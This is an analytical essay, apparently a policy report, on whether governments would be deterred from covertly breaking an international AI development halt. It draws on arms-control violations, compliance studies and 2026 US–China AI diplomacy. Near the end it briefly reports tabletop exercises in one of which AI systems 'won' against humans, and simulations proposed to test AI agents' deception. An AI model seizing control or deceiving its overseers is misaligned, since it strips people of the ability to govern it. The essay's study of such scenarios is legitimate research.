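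The crisis worsened in 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor. The agency warned that it might soon be unable to tell whether any plutonium was missing, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported. The American government considered bombing the site but negotiated instead. In October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

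Detection worked quickly, but the violator got a deal with substantial benefits. The deal probably kept it from making far more plutonium in the 1990s, which may have been the best result available. However, another government watching could have concluded that getting caught was a way to start negotiations.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the American account, given in late 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia secretly began developing a new banned missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The timing suggests that the end of inspections may have contributed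 to the violation, although inspectors stationed at one missile factory might well have missed a missile made elsewhere.

Russia allegedly exploited an exception in the treaty that let a party test a missile at forbidden ranges from a fixed launcher if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

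Coats said that Russia probably expected its work on similar, lawful missiles at the same test site to conceal the violation. He believed that it wanted to threaten Europe while the treaty constrained the United States. Krepon suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what it thought Gorbachev had given away in 1987. Russia denies the violation, so it has given no motive for it.

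American intelligence took about six years to find that a Russian missile violated the INF Treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*. Either analysts disagreed about the missile's range, or the early tests stayed under the treaty's limit. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally accused it in 2014. Even then, the missile was hard to tell from lawful ones. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by The Moscow Times (2017), thought it used the same type of launcher as a permitted missile. That would make every such launcher suspect, which he called "a treaty compliance nightmare".

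The United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans knew. Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its Russian name in late 2017, and then insisted that the missile's range was legal. Russia displayed the missile at a briefing in January 2019, but a reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) pointed out that the briefing didn't address the tests from a fixed launcher.

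By late 2018, Russia had several battalions of the missiles. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Iklé considered this kind of response, a return to having no treaty, a weak deterrent. It is especially weak if the violator wanted to end the treaty anyway.

The violation may still hurt Russia in the long run. The United States has since developed ground-launched missiles that the treaty would have banned. Russia complained about these missiles when it dropped its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. But Russia has not given up the 9M729, which it has reportedly fired at Ukraine (EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile That Killed INF Treaty*).

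### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

Under its 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to only 3.67 per cent and keep only 300 kilograms of the enriched material. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Inspectors at the declared plants would notice such an attempt long before it succeeded. The negotiators had in effect designed the limits to give other states more time to respond.

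Iran had reason to fear exposure if it cheated at undeclared sites. An opposition group had revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders had exposed another at Fordow in 2009. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran did slightly exceed its allowance of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice in 2016, but it sent the surplus abroad both times.

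This record is what one would expect if detection deterred cheating. But Iran also wanted the sanctions relief, and it may not have wanted a bomb at the time, so inspections can't fully explain the record.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. His main objections were that the deal's limits would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. He also distrusted Iran and called the inspections inadequate, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran within the limits. Better monitoring would be unlikely to have resolved his main objections, because they were about the deal's terms.

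Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. From July 2019, it exceeded them in announced steps, hoping to make the remaining parties compensate it for the sanctions. Detection couldn't deter these breaches because Iran wanted everybody to see them. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021 and also reduced the inspectors' access, so the agency knew less about the programme as it became more dangerous.

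On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its separate safeguards obligations, largely because it had failed to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Most of that activity was decades old. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Israel said that Iran was moving towards a weapon, though American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran wasn't building one. The attackers acted on a judgement about what Iran might soon do, as governments would have to under MAIM.

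The strikes caused severe damage. A leaked early American assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said up to two years. The agency estimated that just before the attack Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. It couldn't verify what had happened to this uranium. Iran suspended cooperation in July and the inspectors left. Some later returned to other sites, but at the end of 2025 they still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of United Nations sanctions.

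Bombing can destroy a programme's equipment and also end the inspections that would show what remains. Iran's case may also make compliance look less valuable to other states, because Iran faced renewed sanctions while it was keeping to the limits.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the approximate time before other governments had strong evidence of a violation.

| Case | Apparent aim | Time to strong evidence | Response | Outcome |
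|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Secret weapons for a major war | Over 14 years from the treaty taking effect | Private protests | Civilian sites converted, military ones closed to outsiders |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A cheaper site | Several years into construction | Public accusations, pressure over a new treaty | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it |
| North Korea | Hidden plutonium | One to three years after separation | Demand for inspection, then a bargain | Programme frozen for eight years, bomb test in 2006 |
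| 9M729 | A banned missile | About six years | United States left the treaty | Russia kept the missiles |
| Iran from 2019 | Bargaining power, perhaps a weapons option | None, because Iran announced its steps | Sanctions, then air strikes | Plants damaged, inspectors excluded from them |

All four secret violations came with a cover story. The violators said that the germ laboratories were part of a drug industry, the radar tracked spacecraft, the waste sites were military buildings and the missile had a short range. They may have worried less about being seen than about anyone proving what they were doing. A covert AI project inside a data centre that also served customers would have equally good cover.

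The six-year argument over the radar did little harm, but evidence that arrived this slowly would be useless against a two-week AI breakout. A slow covert project would leave more time for satellites, samples or a defector to reveal something. Even so, the Soviet germ programme involved thousands of people and ran for more than a decade before Pasechnik defected.

Violators mostly changed course when the other side could offer or withhold something they wanted, such as an arms treaty, fuel or aid money. Their behavior also depended on who made the decisions. Soviet generals and scientists, who sometimes misled their own leaders, benefited from violations that diplomats then had to defend. The prospect of detection may do little to deter an official who expects someone else to face the consequences.

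These cases share the main weakness of Koch and colleagues' sample. If 20 governments had considered a violation and fear of exposure had stopped 16, historians would probably know only about the other four, and deterrence would seem to have failed. Undetected violations are also missing, which makes detection seem more effective than it was. Of these cases, only Iran's first years under the deal show a state complying, and why it complied is uncertain.

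The violators also stood to gain much less than many people expect a state to gain from AI. Anthrax stocks and missile battalions don't help a state develop better weapons. Russia's head start gave it some extra missiles, and the United States could respond years later by building its own. A state with a similar head start in AI could use its systems to speed up further research.

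## Statistical studies and experiments on compliance

Case histories leave out the governments that thought about cheating and decided against it. Statistical studies can include those governments by comparing states under a treaty or a threat with states that weren't. Experimenters can change the penalty or the quality of the monitoring and see how compliance changes, although their subjects are people at computers, not governments.

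### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a good record on paper. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from an American think tank, notes that only North Korea has left it in 50 years and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. (North Korea may have hidden enough plutonium for a bomb or two while it was a member, but it tested one only after leaving.)

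That record doesn't show that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. In 2016 the political scientists Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated 13 quantitative studies of the question, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own analysis, which tried to account for states choosing whether to join, found evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation.

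Because states choose whether to join a treaty, its effect on their behaviour is hard to measure. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and sign the treaty, while the other 20 stay out and half of them start a weapons programme. No member has a programme and 50 per cent of non-members do, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Comparing members with non-members could also understate a treaty's effect. If a country stays out but gives up its programme because inspectors have reassured it about its neighbours, the treaty has worked, but the share of non-members with programmes falls.

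Researchers try to correct for this by allowing for other causes of proliferation, such as long rivalries, military disputes and access to sensitive technology from abroad. But nobody can directly measure how much a government wants a bomb, which affects both whether it signs the treaty and whether it builds a bomb. The subtitle of the CSIS article on statistics asks whether the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that researchers could never isolate it with the available data.

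Even an unbiased estimate of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's effect wouldn't show how much detection contributed. Fuhrmann and Lupu offer two reasons why the treaty might work. It gives states better information about one another, so they have more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics helps hold governments to what they signed. A study that compares members with non-members measures the combined effect of both, along with everything else that membership brings.

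### Sanctions that never had to happen

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, looked more directly for governments that had been deterred from seeking nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun one since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Between the earlier programmes and the later ones, the United States made military and economic support conditional on not seeking the bomb, and Congress wrote sanctions into law.

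If the threat of sanctions explains the decline in new nuclear programmes, the decline should be mainly among states that had American support to lose. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds this pattern, with states that depended on the United States less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. He attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions, but the sanctions that the United States actually imposed mostly failed.

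These findings are consistent because a government that fears sanctions enough to be deterred never starts a programme, so the United States imposes them only on governments that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) calls this a selection effect that has largely hidden the policy's success. Anyone who judges sanctions by North Korea would overlook the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred.

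Miller's cases of Pakistan and Taiwan add an exception. A credible threat could stop a programme that was already running if the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. A government that expected the punishment when it began its programme has no new reason to stop when the punishment arrives, so a late threat can change a government's decision only if it had misjudged its rival.

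For an AI halt, this is some of the best evidence that the response states expect can keep them from cheating in the first place. The evidence is weaker for the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because neither depends on the other for its security as Taiwan and South Korea depended on Washington. The policy might work well on a third country considering hosting a covert project. Dependent states also had an American promise of protection, which gave them less need for a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much they were restrained by the fear of losing that protection and how much by the security it gave them.

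A threat of sanctions also implies a promise not to impose them on states that comply. Miller (2019) recommends that governments that strike a bargain with a proliferator make sure sanctions relief comes promptly and is worth something, for instance by guaranteeing exports. He also suggests putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes, even if that means lifting sanctions imposed for unrelated reasons. The threat of a chip cut-off would give China little reason to observe a halt if it expected the United States to maintain the cut-off over something else.

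### What a high rate of compliance proves

States keep most of their treaties most of the time. In the 1990s, a group of scholars often called the managerial school took this as evidence that enforcement hardly matters. Its best-known members, Abram and Antonia Chayes, traced most breaches to ambiguous wording and to governments that could not do what they had promised. In their view, such states need clearer rules or technical help, and punishing them achieves little. Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* summarises the school as holding that formal enforcement provisions are "almost irrelevant".

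Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally complied with treaties and had done so with little enforcement. But they argued that governments choose which treaties to write, and often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties therefore provides almost no evidence about whether states would keep a demanding one without the threat of punishment.

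The compliance condition from the earlier section on simple models shows roughly how much this matters. If compliance is worth 6, getting caught cheating is worth 2 and a successful violation is worth 6.5, a government complies as long as it sees at least an 11 per cent chance of being caught. Most inspection systems could provide that, and so could reporting by a few journalists. If a successful violation is worth 30, the threshold is 86 per cent. A researcher who studied a thousand treaties of the first kind would find excellent compliance and almost no enforcement, but would learn nothing about whether governments would comply with treaties of the second kind.

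An AI halt would be about as demanding as treaties get, since both governments would have to stop doing something that they and their companies badly want to do. The general record of treaty compliance is therefore poor evidence that they would keep it, though this doesn't mean they would cheat. Downs and his colleagues object to inferring from that record that states would comply with demanding treaties, but they leave open how states behave under such treaties, of which there are few.

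The managerial school is more persuasive about small breaches. A halt would involve plenty of ambiguity, since even MIRI's own team has no precise definition of the research it wants to restrict. Governments might also be unable to comply fully. A ministry might sincerely promise to register every cluster and then fail to find the ones its companies had hidden. Iran's two small excesses of heavy water look like this kind of breach, whereas the Soviet germ programme was deliberate. A halt would probably need a quiet way to resolve small, unintended breaches, if only so that governments could save their threats for deliberate ones.

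### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who faces which rules. In the inspection game described earlier, harsher penalties shouldn't reduce cheating, because inspectors inspect less as the penalty rises. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a test of this prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig.

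The players first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then became potential thieves and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10, so mutual theft left both worse off. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could spend 5 points to check, earning 10 if the check exposed a theft. In one version of the experiment, a thief who was caught lost 6 points in the first 15 rounds and 25 in the last 15. The other version reversed the order of the penalties.

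The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Theory | Penalty rises halfway | Penalty falls halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, mild penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, harsh penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, mild penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, harsh penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The theory correctly predicted that inspectors would inspect less when the penalty was harsher, but the drop was 10 to 17 percentage points rather than the predicted 63. Theft fell by about 20 points, although the theory predicted no drop. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reaches the same conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that people learn slowly in this kind of game.

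So penalties deter, at least among people who have studied the game's rules but are far from perfect strategists. But I find another feature of these numbers more worrying for a halt.

Under the harsh penalty, each theft gained 5 points, with 25 deducted if an inspector checked, so stealing was profitable on average only if the chance of inspection was below 20 per cent. The actual chance was usually between 31 and 56 per cent. At 40 per cent, a theft lost the thief 5 points on average, but players still stole in a third to a half of their turns. Detection was about twice as likely as the compliance condition requires, which reduced cheating but did not come close to ending it. Under the mild penalty, theft was profitable on average, yet players held back in roughly a third of their turns.

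One likely reason is that nobody could see the overall rate of inspection. Players learned only what their own inspector had done in each round, and had to estimate the risk from that. The stakes were also small, and some people may have enjoyed stealing. A government deciding whether to break a halt would take more care, but it would have far less experience to draw on than a player in round 25.

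Rauhut and Junker then simulated players to find out what kind of mistake would produce these results. Simulated players who calculated perfectly behaved on average as the theory predicts. The simulation matched the results best when players' decisions were about half calculation and half random noise. As the noise increased, thieves responded more to the penalty and less to the inspector's costs. This qualifies the earlier advice that negotiators should make monitoring cheaper before they argue about sanctions. Cheaper monitoring and harsher penalties will both help if governments are as erratic as the participants in Leipzig, but if governments are much better strategists, harsher penalties will mostly lead inspectors to inspect less.

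### Fines, bonuses and who pays them

A halt could reward compliance as well as punish cheating. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared rewards and punishments in *Encouraging Compliance*, using a similar game in which a worker chooses high or low effort and an employer chooses whether to pay for an inspection. Standard theory predicts that fines for workers caught shirking will reduce shirking, but that bonuses for workers found complying will increase shirking.

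The second prediction follows if the employer pays the bonus, because inspecting an honest worker then costs more. The employer therefore inspects less often, and the worker shirks more. Fines have the opposite effect if the employer keeps the money.

In the experiment, fines did deter. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the research, reports that bonuses didn't make people work harder and that employers and workers together earned 19 per cent more with fines than with bonuses. Workers earned less with fines than without them, so they might not have agreed to fines if asked, whereas states would have to agree to any fines under an AI halt.

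The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a halt, in which the inspecting state loses 1 unit by inspecting and 10 units by missing a violation, and the other state cheats 10 per cent of the time. If the inspecting state also loses 1 unit whenever it finds the other side complying, the equilibrium rate of cheating rises to 18 per cent. If it instead gains 10 units by catching a violation, the rate falls to 5 per cent.

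Most of the responses proposed for AI also harm the state that carries them out. Plan A's mutual destruction of data centres is an extreme case. If the inspecting state loses 5 units by punishing a violation, cheating rises to 20 per cent, because that state has less reason to inspect. A response that compensated the injured state, for example by transferring some of the violator's chips to it, would give it more reason to keep inspecting.

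### When the evidence is unreliable

Two states under a halt would watch each other for years, and their evidence would sometimes be wrong. Economists have studied this kind of situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players see only a noisy signal of what the other did. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, found that players earned less as the noise increased. One would expect this, because a player who can't tell cheating from bad luck will sometimes punish an honest partner.

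Their second, more surprising finding was that with little noise, players earned less than the theoretical maximum that self-interested players could sustain, but with a lot of noise, they earned more than that maximum. Presumably they forgave bad signals that they should have punished according to the theory, and their partners didn't fully exploit this.

Later work supports that explanation. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared how people played when they saw past actions perfectly, when both players saw the same noisy signal, and when each saw a private noisy signal. The private signal is closest to two governments relying on their own spies. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions, but their strategies were more lenient when the monitoring was imperfect.

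Leniency reduces the risk of responding to a false alarm. In the earlier example, a compliant rival had a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a decade. A government that responds only to alarms in two consecutive years would cut the chance of a mistaken response to about 2 per cent. If the agency flags a real project in 90 per cent of years, two alarms would still come within the first two years 81 per cent of the time. However, the cheat could work for an extra year after the first alarm before anyone acted. That delay seems acceptable for a covert project that takes a decade, but not for a two-week breakout.

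Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied how reaction speed affects cooperation. Their subjects acted as competing firms that could keep prices high by restricting output, but saw only noisy prices. The experimenters varied how long subjects had to wait before changing output. Fast reactions ought to help cooperation because a cheat has less time to profit, but they also let players punish after too few signals. With imperfect monitoring, the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared. This is a problem for Aarne and Petrie's idea that an easy exit makes a halt more stable, because a rival that can leave overnight could do so by mistake.

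### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have much more data on punishment than arms controllers do. A 10 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 are the same on average, so a purely calculating offender would treat them alike, but real offenders don't seem to. A review by NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Daniel Nagin, who wrote the 1978 review that Tsebelis cited, has since refined the point in *Deterrence*, where he writes that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the severity of what follows. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful".

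This seems to conflict with the Leipzig experiment, in which a harsher penalty clearly reduced theft. But those players knew the exact penalty and would suffer it within a minute. A burglar may not know the sentence for burglary, and the difference between five years in prison and eight begins only after the fifth year. Treaty penalties could be more like those in Leipzig if the parties wrote them down and imposed them quickly.

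Taken at face value, the research on crime suggests that good monitoring with a moderate response deters better than poor monitoring with a severe one. Iklé would have objected that a burglar who is caught is already in police custody and can't stop the legal process that follows. A nuclear power that is caught remains free and armed, and may be only months from finishing the prohibited work. The prospect of being caught may deter individuals so well on its own because punishment usually follows.

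### Do offenders know the odds?

Deterrence also requires that better policing makes people expect to be caught, and the evidence on this is discouraging. A team led by Gary Kleck interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States about how likely, severe and swift they thought punishment was, and compared the answers with official statistics. People in counties that punished more crime generally didn't think punishment was any more likely.

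According to *Arrested Development*, several earlier studies also found no link between the actual risk of punishment and what people believed it to be. Kleck and Barnes (2013), in *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks*, examined the idea of "collective wisdom", that individual errors might cancel out and leave the average belief in each place roughly right. *Arrested Development* counts their study among those that found no link. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) describes a continuing lack of calibration.

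There are good reasons to think that governments would judge the risk of detection better than survey respondents judge the risk of arrest. Most people who answer a telephone survey aren't planning a robbery and have no reason to know the local arrest rate. A government planning a covert project would ask its intelligence services how likely the other side was to find it, and it would have only one main opponent to study. If governments judged the risk as poorly as the respondents do, a state could spend billions on verification without changing its rival's behaviour.

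A government estimating its chance of being caught would also be studying an opponent that was trying to hide its methods. Burglars can judge their risk from published arrest figures and from friends who have been caught. Governments have seen few violations of arms treaties and none of an AI halt, so a bad estimate could go uncorrected for years. The estimate might also come from officials who wanted the prohibited project to go ahead and who distorted the evidence, as Soviet officials did when they presented a reassuring inspection as evidence of American cheating.

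Penalties are usually easier to see than monitoring, so a government may use the penalties it faces to judge how closely it is being watched. It might take severe penalties as a sign that the state announcing them cares a great deal about cheating and so is watching closely. It might equally conclude that the state is compensating for weak monitoring, which is roughly what the inspection game predicts. A threat of force could therefore raise or lower a government's estimate of its chance of being caught, and nobody seems to have established which is more likely between states.

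No study appears to test whether any of these findings about individuals carry over to states. Governments have analysts and time, which should make them respond more consistently than players in a laboratory. But no police force stands above them, so the victim of a violation has to detect it, judge it and punish it, and may be weaker than the offender. And as in the Soviet cases, the officials who decide to cheat may not suffer for it, whereas a thief in Leipzig paid the fine personally.

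### Exercises with people playing governments

Tabletop exercises come closer to the real decision. Participants play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known exercise on AI races, teams represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years noticed that players often reached international agreements and often tested how robust those agreements were. This gives some reason to hope that people who see a dangerous race will try to stop it, but less reason to hope that they will keep their agreements. However, these are the facilitators' impressions, and they didn't vary the chance of detection between games.

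More recent exercises don't test whether a rival would keep to a halt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times. Players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommended how the US government should respond to an AI crisis.

The AI Futures Project runs exercises closer to the subject, two of which a participant has described. In the first, which resembled Plan A, a competent American government that greatly feared AI led an agreement to pause, the pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and frightened government was China's, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions are very weak evidence, particularly when the organisers decide beforehand that one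 government will be unusually wise, but they suggest that which state wants the halt could matter as much as how well anyone can verify it.

Researchers have also replaced the human players with AI agents. In one simulation, the agents cooperated more when they communicated more. But they were always truthful about their own actions, and the developers suggested testing deception in a later version.

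No exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how often players cheated on a halt under different chances of being caught. Such an exercise would not be hard to run. The organisers could give some teams a 30 per cent chance of discovery and others 80 per cent, let each team start a covert project, and count how many did. They would need many more sessions than these exercises usually have, because a single game yields only one or two decisions about cheating. The players would also know that they faced no real risk of being bombed.

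## What governments and experts expect about detection

Governments have said a lot about whether they could verify limits on AI, but almost nothing about whether a rival would catch them breaking those limits. An American official who says that a halt couldn't work may doubt that the United States would catch China cheating, or that China expects to be caught. These doubts point to different failures. The table below reuses the earlier example, in which a government complies if it thinks the chance of being caught is at least 50 per cent, and adds the assumption that Washington signs only if it thinks its chance of catching China is at least that high.

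| Chance of catching China, as Washington sees it | The same chance, as Beijing sees it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Washington signs and China complies |
| 80% | 30% | Washington signs and China cheats |
| 30% | 80% | China would comply, but Washington doesn't sign |
| 30% | 30% | Washington doesn't sign, and China would have cheated |

The table omits the actual chance of detection because that chance matters only after both governments have decided. A halt also requires the same two judgements to be favourable when China is watching the United States.

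### American doubts

In September 2026, David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept any promise about AI. He contrasted this with the Cold War, when the worry was Soviet nuclear weapons. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, playing on Reagan's "trust, but verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

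Sacks ruled out verifying any Chinese commitment. As a description of 2026, this is fairly close to the view of Harack and colleagues, who think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is harder to defend as a claim about later years, because limits on missile numbers also looked unverifiable until states could count silos by satellite.

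His remark was about what the United States could find, and he didn't discuss what China believes. The remark may still affect that belief, since a Chinese official arguing for a covert project could quote it.

Better detection might satisfy Sacks, but it probably wouldn't satisfy President Trump, who objects mainly to anything that might make America lose its lead. Trump says the country leading in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States. In mid-September he rejected the idea of a slowdown, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), the term his administration now uses for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day he said the two countries could set up safeguards together. But he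 added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks with China, gave a different reason on 8 September, saying the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, offers two readings. Bessent may have meant that Chinese cooperation would change the American position, or the position may be fixed and China a convenient excuse.

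Officials have reasons to exaggerate their doubts about verification. A government that doesn't want a halt can blame verification, which sounds better than admitting that it hopes to win. A government that wants a halt might claim that its satellites are useless so that it can get inspectors into Chinese data centres. Suppose an administration that thought verification impossible would say so publicly 90 per cent of the time, and one that thought it possible would still call it impossible 60 per cent of the time. A listener who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the administration thought verification impossible should raise that to only 60 per cent after hearing it say so.

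### What Beijing has said

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the American chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown and for cooperation with China to achieve it. In the same essay, he also wanted the United States to keep its best chips from China to slow Chinese progress. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook.

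Both replies were about who would lose from a slowdown, not whether anyone could verify one. Friedman expected Beijing to raise the same objection to Plan A.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that same weekend in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He warned that people with "ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political system, and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a danger to the country's infrastructure. He also accused some countries of using "national security" as a pretext to restrict access to advanced technology. The Insider, drawing on the *Washington Post*, presents the article as a response to Amodei's proposal, but it came out within a day of the essay and was probably written earlier.

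Chen's views matter more than most because his ministry is China's main spy agency. Before starting a covert project, China's leaders would presumably ask the ministry how well American intelligence could detect it. The article, as reported, doesn't indicate what the ministry would answer. It does show that Chen regards American AI as a threat, which might lead him to welcome a halt that bound American companies, or to want a Chinese system strong enough to resist theirs.

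State media have come closer to setting terms. In the weeks before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, an account linked to state media, posted that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules were "equally effective" for its own companies. The Center for American Progress quotes what seems to be the same post, which asks why the United States doesn't first investigate companies like Anthropic and subject them to third-party audits. The post also calls for both sides to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition.

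China's doubts are at least partly about detection. Beijing would have to know whether an American company was obeying the rules, and it doesn't trust Washington to tell it.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the condition already, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. The White House has since added to these measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models.

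A company that hires its own auditor is unlikely to reassure a foreign government. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that companies' reports on their own models can't replace external oversight and verification. An auditor might also confirm that a model was safe without asking whether the company was training a better one elsewhere.

Some people close to the Chinese government are friendlier to cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that there was "a growing need" for it and that the two countries should build up their dialogue. A September report on frontier AI risks, linked to the Chinese internet regulator, covers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and calls for testing and monitoring. In an opinion piece published in Arabic, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns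 Hopkins University, describes the report and notes that a reader could mistake it for an American or European document (Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, or "What the West has not understood about AI safety in China").

All of this suggests that China takes the risks seriously, which makes a halt more valuable to it. It doesn't show that China would accept foreign inspectors, or whether China thinks the United States could find a covert project. China has little reason to disclose that view, because the United States would refuse to sign if China called American intelligence inadequate, and calling it excellent would weaken China's case for any exemption from inspection.

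### The November talks

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The next exchange was due by November.

Little of what Trump and Xi said about AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned verification. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He said no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mention the agreement. Rediff's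 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report on the meeting, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. That may be tolerable for such a rule, because a general who lets a machine start a battle endangers his own side first. A halt would require governments to give up something they want, so it couldn't rely on self-interest in place of monitoring.

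The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. Officials had been relying on direct contact with one another, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, but neither appears to have published results.

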